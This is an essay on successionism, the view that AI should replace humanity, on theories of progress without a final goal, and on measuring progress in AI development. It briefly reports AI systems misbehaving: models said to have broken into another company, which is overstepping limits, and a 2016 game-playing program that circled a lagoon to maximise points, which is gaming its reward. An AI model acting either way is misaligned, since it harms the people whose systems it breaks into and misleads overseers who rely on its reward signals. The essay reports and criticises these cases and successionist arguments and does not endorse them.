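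The second premise relies on evolution having selected traits that helped our ancestors survive, not traits that made them happy. It left us with ageing bodies, desires that nothing satisfies, and cruelty toward outsiders. A designer could leave all this out, but leaving out the vices may be the hardest part, because the engineers who build today's most capable systems don't choose their traits one at a time. They train a network and then find out what it does. In 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into another company.

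Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't make ourselves a little better off if future generations will be much worse off as a result. His example is climate change, where a well-known complication is that our energy choices also affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people who live in a hotter world may owe their existence to the policies that heated it, and if their lives are worth living, those policies haven't made them worse off. To explain why the policies are still wrong, we have to compare different possible people and say that we should have chosen the better-off ones. Shiller argues that we should then also choose the better-off ones when they are artificial.

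He adds that nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

This is a clever argument, but there is another explanation for why ruining the climate is wrong. Perhaps people owe future generations a decent life rather than the best possible one. A policy that leaves people without enough food or water fails that standard, but having ordinary human children in good conditions meets it. Future benefits could still outweigh some harms, but we would have no duty to replace every decent life with a better one.

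The fourth premise needs some theory of how to add up well-being, and Shiller deliberately doesn't choose one. Take a stock of 1,000 units of resources and three kinds of creature:

| Creature | Well-being of each | Resources each needs | Number supported | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flourishing artificial creatures | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Barely contented artificial creatures | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

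If only the total counts, the flourishing creatures should replace humans, and the barely contented ones should then replace them. Shiller requires successors' lives to be significantly better than ours, which excludes the barely contented creatures, but he needs a reason other than the total for requiring this. If the average counts instead, the flourishing creatures are only twice as good as people, and their efficient use of resources adds nothing.

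Shiller also answers the objection that struggle and failure give life depth. He agrees that they may, but he doubts that evolution gave us exactly the right amount, and he says designers could build in whatever amount is best. Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. He thinks it will probably be easier to start again than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need farmland and houses.

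The last objection is that humanity adds to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and pandas do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than people are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth too, because wild animals suffer so much. He acknowledges that readers can treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

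### Worthy of what?

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants to set the standard for a successor before anyone builds it. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor must be conscious and must keep developing new powers to survive, act and explore.

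The first criterion, consciousness, rules out Bostrom's Disneyland, if anyone can work out how to test for it. The second, developing new powers, is much harder to justify. Developing new powers is good if they serve something good, but a tyrant also wants more of them. A being could meet both criteria and still be miserable or treat everyone else terribly. If Faggella replies that such a being wouldn't be morally valuable, then kindness and well-being must also be criteria, and new powers are valuable only when accompanied by both.

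The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one of Faggella's symposiums at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox published her account the following May as *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy, but Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

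The guests wanted different futures for humanity. Some hoped to enhance human beings and keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and let it direct its own evolution, though he thought only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

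That last thought is a weak argument. Libraries also preserve human writing, but few people would be consoled if libraries outlived us.

Samuel says that successionism, the view that AI should or may take humanity's place, is not a fringe position. Her evidence shows that it has supporters in influential places, but an invitation-only meeting can't show how many. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the writer David A. Price's name for such people in the *Wall Street Journal*, "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline overstates the matter, since the article describes some of them as "pretty okay" with the end of humanity, which is different from hoping for it.

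Most public arguments about AI and extinction are about what to expect, not whether extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk. On extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests aren't a random sample, but this is some evidence that successionists are still unusual even among people who talk about AI for a living.

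### The charge of speciesism

According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a pain matters equally whoever feels it, so disregarding an animal's pain because of its species is like disregarding a person's pain because of their race.

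If machines can suffer, the same argument applies to them, and their suffering would matter even though they are machines. But taking a being's interests into account doesn't require giving it our place, just as thinking that dogs deserve consideration doesn't imply that they should replace cats.

Singer's argument counts against ranking beings by intelligence. He points out that greater intelligence doesn't entitle one human to use another, and asks why it should entitle humans to use animals. Kulveit quotes Faggella as looking forward to a being that is "above man as man is above rodents". On Singer's view, such a being would have no right to disregard our interests, just as we have no right to disregard a rat's.

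The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the charge itself. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, he argues that we can care about human beings without showing that they matter to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thinks someone's being human can be a reason for us to help them. Williams imagines that wise and benevolent aliens arrive, study us carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

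Critics reply that racists ask that question too. Williams thought the cases were different because racists usually feel they have to defend themselves with further claims, such as that the other race is stupid or dangerous, and those claims are false. Loyalty to humanity doesn't need any such claims. That seems right, but loyalty has limits. We may side with our own family against strangers who want its house, but not if the family is holding the strangers captive. Williams gives people a reason to refuse to be replaced, but not a reason to mistreat conscious machines.

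Samuel makes the related point that value is always value *to* someone, not value from a neutral point of view. A successionist can accept this, since things would matter to conscious machines too. But the successionist can then no longer appeal to a neutral point of view to argue that the machines' lives are worth more than ours.

### What a better substitute leaves out

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, defended a kind of conservatism in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, not just to maximize the value in the world. For example, you would have a reason not to destroy a good painting in exchange for a slightly better one. Cohen thought that someone who would always make the exchange values only the value the painting contains, not the painting itself.

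This applies to Shiller, who treats humanity as a rather inefficient way to turn resources into well-being. It also explains what is odd about his token communities. A few thousand people on a reserve would preserve the species, but most of the world's languages, cities, friendships and arguments would be gone.

Cohen gave existing things extra weight, but he didn't think they should always win, and he offered no formula for how much weight they should get. If the successors' lives were vastly better than ours, his principle alone might not be enough reason to keep us. The principle also applies only to things that already exist, so it doesn't cover people who might live in the year 3000. It can still protect the long human history that they would continue.

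In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks how the end of that history would affect people alive now. He imagines that you will live to old age and die peacefully, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days later. He also considers a world, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody will die early. He expects that in both cases people would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher would see less point in working on a cure for cancer that might take fifty years, and even writing a novel or learning history might seem less worthwhile. Scheffler concludes that much of the meaning in our lives depends on strangers who haven't been born yet.

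His claim is a guess about psychology, and some people would no doubt go on enjoying dinner with friends. But if it is even partly right, Shiller can't call extinction a small loss for us, so his third premise doesn't apply.

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses the same idea to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If what matters is that human-like lives continue after ours, artificial beings could live those lives and give our own more meaning. This works better for some projects than for others. A mathematician might be happy for machines to carry on with her proofs. The cancer researcher has less reason to be pleased, since machines don't get cancer, and parents who want grandchildren may not accept a robot instead. Successors that resembled us more closely could better take over what we care about, but there would be less reason to replace us with them.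 Danaher's argument also supports creating artificial offspring in addition to human children, not in place of them.

### Who would have to agree?

Kulveit objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so the main ways of replacing humanity are force and trickery. Shiller rules out force and leaves everyone free to have children, but his proposal is unlikely to work under those conditions.

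Suppose 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people were persuaded to have no children, while the remaining 80 million refused, averaged three children per woman and passed their refusal on to those children. That group would grow by about half each generation and reach eight billion within twelve generations. Even if everyone agreed to stop at one child per woman, the population would only halve each generation, and it would take about a thousand years to fall from eight billion to one person.

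A purely voluntary extinction therefore requires nearly everyone to agree, and their descendants to keep agreeing for centuries. If some people refused, the machines or their supporters could take the land and energy those people need, but that would be replacement by force even if nobody used weapons.

Unanimous agreement would remove the objection about consent, at least for people alive at the time. (Future beings can't be asked, whether they are the people who would never be born or the artificial creatures who would exist instead.) Kulveit also suggests waiting until people have become wiser, individually and together. A wiser humanity might still decide to hand over to machines. He thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might be desirable one day, then act as though they had defended the form that is likely to happen if nobody prevents it.

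### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit is mainly interested in why successionism appeals to people, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they build it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. It is also sad to imagine becoming obsolete, frightening to think about extinction, and unpleasant to be on the losing side of history, and most people have learned to expect technology to make life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions by casting the builders as heroes and the catastrophe as a happy ending. Kulveit thinks ideas that relieve widespread discomfort tend to spread, just as ideas that help people predict the weather do. He mentions other beliefs that relieve the same discomfort, such as that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first.

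This may well be how some people came to believe it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A man may believe his flight will land safely because he can't bear to think otherwise, and he is probably right. Kulveit knows this. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he says he is setting its truth aside and puts his arguments against it in an appendix.

The other side can give the same kind of explanation. Shiller says that creatures attached to their own existence are understandably reluctant to accept his conclusion, and he compares the attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Evolution would have given us that attachment whether or not humanity deserved to survive. If a suspicious origin were enough to refute a belief, both views would be false, even though one says that we should replace humanity and the other says that we shouldn't.

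Kulveit's account can reduce the weight we give to the number of people who believe in successionism. If the view would spread through AI companies equally well whether it was true or false, its popularity there is no evidence either way. He expects the discomfort, and so the pressure to relieve it, to be greatest among people closest to the development of advanced AI. Researchers could use a survey to check whether successionism is more common among these people, but they would also have to find out whether these people adopted the view after they started building AI or took the job because they already held it.

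## Can there be progress without a final goal?

Shiller and Faggella both describe a state of the world that they would like history to reach, and their critics mostly object to that state. But many changes that people call progress were made without such a goal. The surgeons who began to use ether in 1846 wanted to stop their patients from screaming, and they had no picture of perfect surgery.

In the abstract for a lecture at Temple University, the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes pragmatic from teleological progress. People make pragmatic progress by solving problems they have now, whether or not this brings them nearer to a goal. We measure teleological progress, such as a hiker's approach to a summit, by the distance that remains. Kitcher used the distinction to challenge the common opinion that the sciences make progress and the arts don't. Nobody can say what the final painting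 would look like, but the Florentine painters who worked out the rules of perspective in the fifteenth century solved a problem that had defeated their teachers.

If all progress were teleological, anyone who denied that history has a destination would also have to deny that it contains progress. The concept of pragmatic progress allows them to deny the destination and still believe in progress, provided that we can say what makes a change an improvement.

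### Moving away from ignorance

The idea goes back to the last pages of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn, a historian of science, suggested that science evolves from what people know at the time, not toward a complete and true account of nature. He took the model from Darwin. In Kuhn's view, the idea that evolution had no preset goal disturbed Darwin's readers more than their descent from apes did. Evolution had produced eyes and hands without such a goal. Science might likewise produce ever more accurate and specialized theories, because each generation of scientists keeps whatever best handles its current problems.

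Kuhn accepted that Newton's mechanics solves problems better than Aristotle's, and Einstein's better than Newton's. But he thought that if physicists were closing in on the truth, their pictures of the world should converge, and he didn't think they did. In some important respects, he thought, Einstein's general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. (For Newton a force pulls a falling stone down, whereas for Aristotle and Einstein the stone falls naturally.) A defender of convergence can reply that physicists' predictions were converging even if their pictures weren't, since Einstein's equations give almost exactly Newton's results for slow objects in weak gravity.

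Counting solved problems is also hard because new theories can lose solutions that old ones had. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escapes when things burn. Lavoisier's theory of oxygen explained burning much better but left the resemblance unexplained, and scientists didn't have a good explanation for about a century. Most people would still call the change progress, but to do so they have to weigh the problems it solved against the one it reopened.

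In *Aimless Progress*, a 2025 draft, Kabir Bakshi tries to go further than Kuhn, whose view he regards as still goal-directed because it gives science the function of solving problems. He proposes that a development counts as scientific progress for a group of scientists in a particular situation if it improves their inquiry. This fits how scientists reward each other's work. About eighty of the hundred most cited scientific papers are about methods, and the most cited describes how to measure the amount of protein in a solution. A method is neither true nor false, so theories that define progress as the growth of truth have trouble explaining why a new method counts as progress.

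Defenders of those theories can say that methods *promote* the discovery of truths. Bakshi replies that almost anything might do that. General Lee's defeat at Appomattox helped to end the American Civil War, and peace may have freed money for research, but nobody counts the defeat as a contribution to science. The example is also a problem for Bakshi, because if peace restored a laboratory's funding, it improved the inquiry of the people who worked there. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as an improvement, which he leaves to context.

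### Learning how to learn

In *Précis*, the Berlin philosopher Rahel Jaeggi (2025) thinks that societies move from one problem to the next with no last one in sight, much as the inventor of the wheel wasn't trying to build a racing car. The same problem can also have several solutions. For example, medieval Europeans who were short of clean water brewed beer, while Koreans made soup. So societies that take different paths aren't necessarily ahead of or behind one another, which answers part of Herder's complaint about historians who see one common endeavour in the past.

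For Jaeggi, whether a change is progress depends on how it comes about. If you woke up one morning able to fly, you might be delighted, but she would not say you had made progress in flying. She describes a farming society in a drought. The lack of food is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no granaries, it also has a second-order problem, because something in its institutions or beliefs prevents it from responding. Rain would end the famine but leave the second-order problem unsolved. A society makes progress when it overcomes such obstacles to learning, and it regresses when they block it or make it unlearn what it knew.

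Her definition is stricter than Ayala's, which counts any directional change that is also an improvement and so could include a long run of good luck. It also picks out something useful, because a society that has learned how to learn has a fair chance against problems nobody foresaw, whereas one that was merely lucky with the weather does not.

But a group that learns well can still be dangerous. A secret police force might study why each uprising took it by surprise, reform its training and become much better at noticing its mistakes. If only the manner of the change mattered, this would be progress. Jaeggi can reply that a change has to fit with the rest of social life, and that advances in production that go badly for individuals or for the world are not progress at all. This reply correctly rules out the police force's reforms, but it relies on how well people fare, which is a matter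 of results.

She would resist this conclusion, because she thinks we learn what is good by making progress and don't need to know it beforehand. Kitcher similarly holds that ethical truth is "what you get by making progressive steps". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks morality began as a remedy for "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignored each other's interests or wishes. Such failures could be disastrous in small bands that competed for scarce resources, so people adopted rules that made them give weight to what others wanted even when they felt no sympathy. On his view, moral progress consists in refining these rules.

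Kitcher needs a kind of long-term moral progress to make ethics objective without crossing Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", but Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, question whether such progress is likely. Suppose a rule stops the young men of a band from fighting each other by sending them to raid the neighbours. The rule cures an altruism failure inside the band, but whether it is moral progress depends on whether the neighbours count morally, and the rule's success doesn't show whether they do.

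### A standard doesn't need a summit

If every claim of improvement needs a standard, perhaps it also needs a final goal. Bakshi tests this worry with the example of a runner training for a 26.2-mile marathon. She runs 15 miles one week and 17 the next. We can say that she is now 9.2 miles short of her goal instead of 11.2, or that she ran two miles farther than last week. The second description doesn't mention a goal, but it still needs a standard by which farther is better. Bakshi replies that this standard comes from the norms of long-distance running, by which farther is better whether or not there is a race.

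He is right that the runner can have a standard without a final state. Progress by a standard can also differ from progress toward a final state. Many coaches tell runners to cut their distance in the last weeks before a marathon so that they start rested. A runner who goes from 20 miles to 8 is getting worse by the standard of distance but may be on schedule for the race.

A standard can rank things even if nothing ranks highest. Whole numbers, for example, can be ranked by size, though there is no largest one. Even when something does rank highest, we can often ignore it. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen points out that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world. We need only their own heights to tell that Denali, at 6,190 metres, is higher than Kilimanjaro, at 5,895 metres.

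Sen was arguing against political philosophers, above all John Rawls, who begin by describing a perfectly just society. The people who campaigned against slavery didn't have to agree on what such a society would be like. Sen also argued that knowing the ideal may not help. Suppose you like red wine best, white wine next and a mixture of the two least. The mixture is closer to red than white wine is, but if there isn't enough red for everyone, white is still the better choice.

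To judge progress, we need a standard that stays the same while we make the comparison. A town that is short of houses might build them on its fields, then find itself short of fields twenty years later and pull the houses down. Each step solved the town's most pressing problem at the time, but the town ended up where it started. Under any fixed standard, the two steps can't both have been improvements. Pragmatic progress therefore requires counting the problems each solution creates as well as those it removes.

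People may also change their standard for good reasons, as when they come to believe that animal pain matters. They then have to judge the earlier steps again, and some may no longer count as progress.

### When the way up leads down

A fixed standard doesn't determine how far ahead we should look. Imagine a path whose heights at successive points are 2, 5, 4 and 9. Someone who takes a step only if it leads upward will walk from 2 to 5 and stop, because the next step leads down. They will never reach the point two steps further on, which is almost twice as high.

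Whether they should go on depends on what they know. Suppose that they can't see past the dip. They think there is a probability *p* that the path climbs to 9, and that otherwise it stays at 4, with no way back. If they want the greatest height on average, they should go on when

$$9p + 4(1-p) > 5$$

which is true if *p* is greater than one in five. If the alternative to the climb is a fall to 0, *p* has to be more than five in nine. If they can turn back at no cost, even a small chance of reaching 9 is worth a look. So the case for accepting a temporary loss depends heavily on how bad the failure would be and whether people could undo it. It doesn't depend on knowing the highest point anywhere. The walker only has to look two steps ahead instead of one.

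Some improvements can't happen gradually. In September 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, which matched its neighbours and suited most of its cars. Switching in stages, with lorries first and cars a month later, would have been worse than keeping all traffic on either side.

The philosopher A. John Simmons used the mountain analogy to defend Rawls against Sen. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), he argued that the relative height of two lower peaks settles which one to climb only if both are on equally good routes to the highest. Someone who wants perfect justice may therefore have reason to reject an improvement that doesn't lead toward it.

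Gerald Gaus, another political philosopher, examined this reply in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictured a landscape in which every point is a possible society and its height is how just that society is. If the landscape has a single smooth peak, people who keep climbing will reach the top without knowing what it looks like, and Sen is right. If the heights are scattered at random, a society that closely resembles the ideal may still be terrible, so the ideal is useless as a guide. An ideal can guide reform only between these extremes, where there are several peaks but similar societies are usually about equally just.

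In such a landscape, the best improvement within reach may lie in one direction and the ideal in another, so people have to decide which to pursue. Gaus calls this the Choice. People know a fair amount about societies similar to their own and very little about distant ones, so those who turn toward the ideal give up a fairly reliable gain for one they are largely guessing at. If they do this every time, they let a possibly mistaken vision govern everything they do, which is what Gaus's title means by tyranny.

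Gaus's argument leaves room for crossing a dip in some cases. Sweden was justified in crossing one when it switched to driving on the right, and it could look at other countries that already did so. There is no civilization run by superintelligent machines to look at, so a promise that one will be worth large losses on the way deserves much less trust.

### The wine that nobody drinks

Some aims have no highest point. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes him asking when we should drink the wine if it "continues to get better forever".

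Suppose its quality after *n* years is

$$q_n = 100 - \frac{100}{2^n}$$

The wine is worthless at first, reaches a value of 50 after a year and about 97 after five years, and then slowly approaches 100. Someone who lives forever and always holds out for something better will find on every anniversary that the wine would be better if they waited another year. They never drink it, so they get nothing, although drinking it on any anniversary would have given them at least 50.

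Suppose the drinker has a 2 per cent chance each year of dying before opening the bottle. The best plan is then to drink it after five years, because beyond that point the risk of dying outweighs the improvement in the wine. But the risk of death doesn't always give the drinker a reason to stop waiting. If the wine improved by 3 per cent every year without limit, each extra year of waiting would still raise the average result by almost 1 per cent. A drinker who aimed for the best average result would keep waiting, with less than a 2 per cent chance of being alive after 200 years.

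In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that searching for the best plan is often a mistake. He describes an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices, the first of which is easier to reach. Going to the first office looks like the better plan. But going to the second and then recharging the battery is better than only going to the first, and going to the first and then recharging is better still. Almost any limited plan can be improved by adding another useful step. Pollock therefore recommends finding a good overall plan and improving it as better ones come along.

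Even this advice fails if the drinker applies it carelessly to the wine, because on the fifth anniversary it is better to wait for the sixth. At some point the drinker has to stop revising the plan. Benjamin Franklin understood this. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen, and ordered the cities to spend part of the accumulated money after 100 years and the rest after 200, although he could have made the final sum larger by choosing 300.

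"Ever-greater intelligence" is an aim of the same kind. If people want intelligence in order to find cures, a cleverer system would always find them faster, but anyone who keeps putting all their resources into building the next system will never cure anybody. If they want intelligence for its own sake, they can never have enough, because a higher level would always be better.

One way out is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough. A drinker who is content with 95 opens the bottle after five years. The drinker has to get that number from what the wine is for, not from the wine itself. For example, it might be for a birthday dinner with friends who can't taste the difference above 95. A sensible threshold for intelligence would also have to come from its uses, and different uses would give different thresholds.

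Another reply is that intelligence isn't much like a bottle, which people can open only once. It is more like a cask from which they can draw a glass every year while the rest improves. That is a fair point, and it turns the problem into one of deciding how much to use now and how much to invest. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey studied this problem for a whole nation in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He concluded that a nation should save far more than most people would suggest, but not everything. (To get a definite answer he assumed a highest possible level of well-being, which he called Bliss. Without some such limit, the sums may not settle how much to save.)

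A third reply looks for value in the activity itself. In *Midlife* (2017), the philosopher Kieran Setiya divides activities into telic and atelic ones, terms he takes from linguistics. Walking home is telic, because it aims at a state in which it is over. Going for a walk is atelic: you can stop, but there is nothing to finish. Setiya thinks that a life devoted to telic projects has a fault built into it. Until you succeed you don't have what you want, and once you succeed you have lost the project that gave your days their meaning. Listening to music or spending time with friends doesn't have this fault, because you already have what you want while you are doing it. (Bakshi uses "atelic" differently, for theories that explain progress without mentioning a final goal.)

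The pursuit of ever-greater intelligence has the drawbacks of both. It has no finish, like a walk, but it lacks a walk's satisfaction because each level matters mainly as a step to the next. People who love research for its own sake avoid this problem, but they value thinking and finding things out, which they can enjoy without becoming more intelligent every year. Setiya's reply also covers only part of what makes research worthwhile, since patients want to get well, however absorbing their doctors found the work.

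### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

The same questions arise when people choose an aim for a whole society. Utopians try to build the best society by first agreeing on a design, then judging every reform by whether it brings society closer to that design. Their record is poor. In Plato's *Republic*, the most famous early design, officials censor poets and secretly arrange who has children with whom. A utopia also has to suit people who want different things and keep changing their minds.

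The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "protopia" in 2011 for a society that is slightly better than it was last year, perhaps by 1 or 2 per cent. If we could measure such gains, 1 per cent a year would multiply the total by 2.7 in a century, and 2 per cent by more than seven. Kelly expects every gain to bring new problems, as ships brought shipwrecks and cheap food brought obesity. He still counts the result as progress because people end up with more choices. Three hundred years ago, most people could only be farmers or farmers' wives, or perhaps blacksmiths or bakers.

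Kelly proposes that we find out what harm our inventions do, invent remedies, and then watch the remedies for new harm. Most philosophers who defend progress now hold a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emerging consensus that progress is possible but not guaranteed, and that it is open-ended, local and uneven.

Kelly argues against utopia partly because, without problems, people would have little reason to advance. That may be true, but it doesn't justify keeping a problem we can solve, just as we wouldn't bring back smallpox to stimulate medicine. Measuring progress by what people can do also needs care, because a new poison gas adds to that too. And gains compound only while nothing interrupts them. A catastrophe that destroyed four-fifths of what people had built up would undo about 160 years of gains at 1 per cent a year. Kelly accepts this and wants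 institutions that watch for asteroids and nuclear war, so his protopians have to look further ahead than next year.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that small steps are not enough when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects with superintelligence. A rule to fix the most urgent problem first doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and it may favour quick gains that do lasting damage. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a third aim, viatopia, which is a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is.

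MacAskill compares people without a final goal to hikers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground, where they can see. Somebody at 5 on the path may be able to see the 9 beyond the dip. He would have us work now on things that are useful whatever people later decide to aim for, and his provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and ways to avoid war. He would also have us work on the conditions for deciding well, such as keeping many futures possible and helping better arguments to win over time. On this view, greater intelligence is worth having as a means, and only if it doesn't close off too many futures.

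These views lead to different approaches to practical decisions, such as whether to let parents edit their embryos' genes. A utopian would ask whether editing produces the kind of people the ideal society needs. A protopian would probably allow it for one serious disease, watch the children's health for years and then consider the next disease. Someone who wants a viatopia would first ask whether later generations could undo the changes, and whether one group's preferences about children might become permanent.

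MacAskill's aim also has difficulties. He wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but whatever makes good institutions hard to overturn also makes their mistakes hard to correct. Delaying a choice to keep options open can also rule some out. A girl who wants to dance professionally, for example, has to start training long before she has explored the alternatives. And people who value different futures will disagree about which options are worth keeping.

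MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity debates what the best future would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia. The risk is that another century of debate could always improve the decision a little, so those in charge could keep postponing it, as Pollock's drinker keeps putting off opening the bottle. People would lose much less than the drinker does, as long as they lived well in the meantime. But MacAskill's list covers what a society needs in order to choose its future more fully than what would make life good while it is choosing.

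## What should count as progress in building AI?

People who build AI need a measure of success they can check every week, and nobody can check that often whether life has become better. So they count what is easy to count, such as test scores, lines of code and revenue. These mostly reflect how capable their systems are, so they can easily start to treat greater capability as progress. This does little harm as long as more capable systems also do more good, but measures tend to stop matching the things they stand for.

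### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a problem with using statistics to steer an economy. The amount of money in circulation had seemed to move with spending, so governments hoped to control one through the other. But when they tried, banks and their customers changed how they handled money, and the relationship broke down. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

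The measure is a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what we care about. Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between writing code and testing it, and that useful software needs both:

$$\text{usefulness} = \sqrt{\text{hours writing} \times \text{hours testing}}$$

If she writes for two hours and tests for eight, the usefulness is 4. If a manager rewards her for the amount of code, she will write for five hours and test for five, which raises the usefulness to 5, the highest possible value. But if the manager keeps rewarding this proxy, she will write for eight hours, which lowers the usefulness to 4, and then for ten, which lowers it to zero, even though the amount of code keeps rising. So a long record of a proxy and a goal rising together doesn't show that they will continue to.

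A proxy can also mislead even when nobody changes their behaviour, because every test score is partly luck. If luck varies as much between AI systems as ability does, a system that scores 20 points above average is typically about 10 points better than average. A company that tests a hundred versions and publishes the best score has partly selected for luck.

Machines can pursue a proxy more single-mindedly than people do. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which players get by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

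### Much more code, a few more releases

Software is a good place to look for such gaps because programmers leave records at every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared programmers who had adopted an AI tool with similarly active programmers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

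Their main measure was the commit, a batch of related changes that a programmer saves together. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The gains were much smaller at later stages:

| Output per programmer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
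|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

(The figure for releases leaves out the agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves.)

People might adopt AI tools when they are about to get busy. To check this, the researchers looked at programmers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features. These programmers also became more active at first, but the increase soon faded, whereas the increase with AI tools lasted at least 30 weeks.

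Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, test it and decide what to publish. In a simplified version of their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor of *x* and people do the same amount of work at the next stage, the output of that next stage grows by a factor of

$$y = \left(\frac{0.75}{x^3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

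However large *x* becomes, *y* never exceeds about 1.59. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases. By this formula, three times as much code produces about 9 per cent more releases, and even infinite code would produce less than 10 per cent more. The researchers call their model highly stylized, but it fits the results for tools that only complete code, which raised lines of code by 228 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. Agents did better than the model predicts, probably because they also help with later stages. The bottleneck could move again if AI learns to do more of the reviewing and testing.

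The researchers also looked at whether people used the new software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps also stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps aren't reaching people. I think that conclusion is a little hasty, because if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number that reached ten ratings rose by a third, even though their share fell from 21 to 14 per cent.

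AI tools have brought enormous progress if we measure it by code written, moderate progress if we measure it by software released, and none so far if we measure it by total use in the app stores. It is harder to tell whether users are better off. Someone who builds an app to keep track of their own medicines needs only one user, and many companies write software for themselves that never appears in a store. The researchers also can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people just haven't found them yet.

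These measures diverged without anyone cheating, so this isn't quite a case of Goodhart's law. It would become one if companies started rewarding programmers for commits. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer instead suggests moving people and money to the late stages, where the work now piles up.

### Four stated aims

If capability is only a proxy, the people who pursue it should be able to say what it is a proxy for and when they would stop. They might stop, for example, once they have enough capability for that purpose or find that more would be too dangerous.

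In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) comes closest to treating capability as the goal. He writes that growth is progress and that intelligence makes everything better, and he wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He does name other goals, such as cures, abundance and the spread of life to other planets. But if intelligence makes everything better, less of it would never serve those goals, so his calling it a means makes no practical difference. He also doesn't accept danger as a reason to stop, since he compares slowing AI down to murder.

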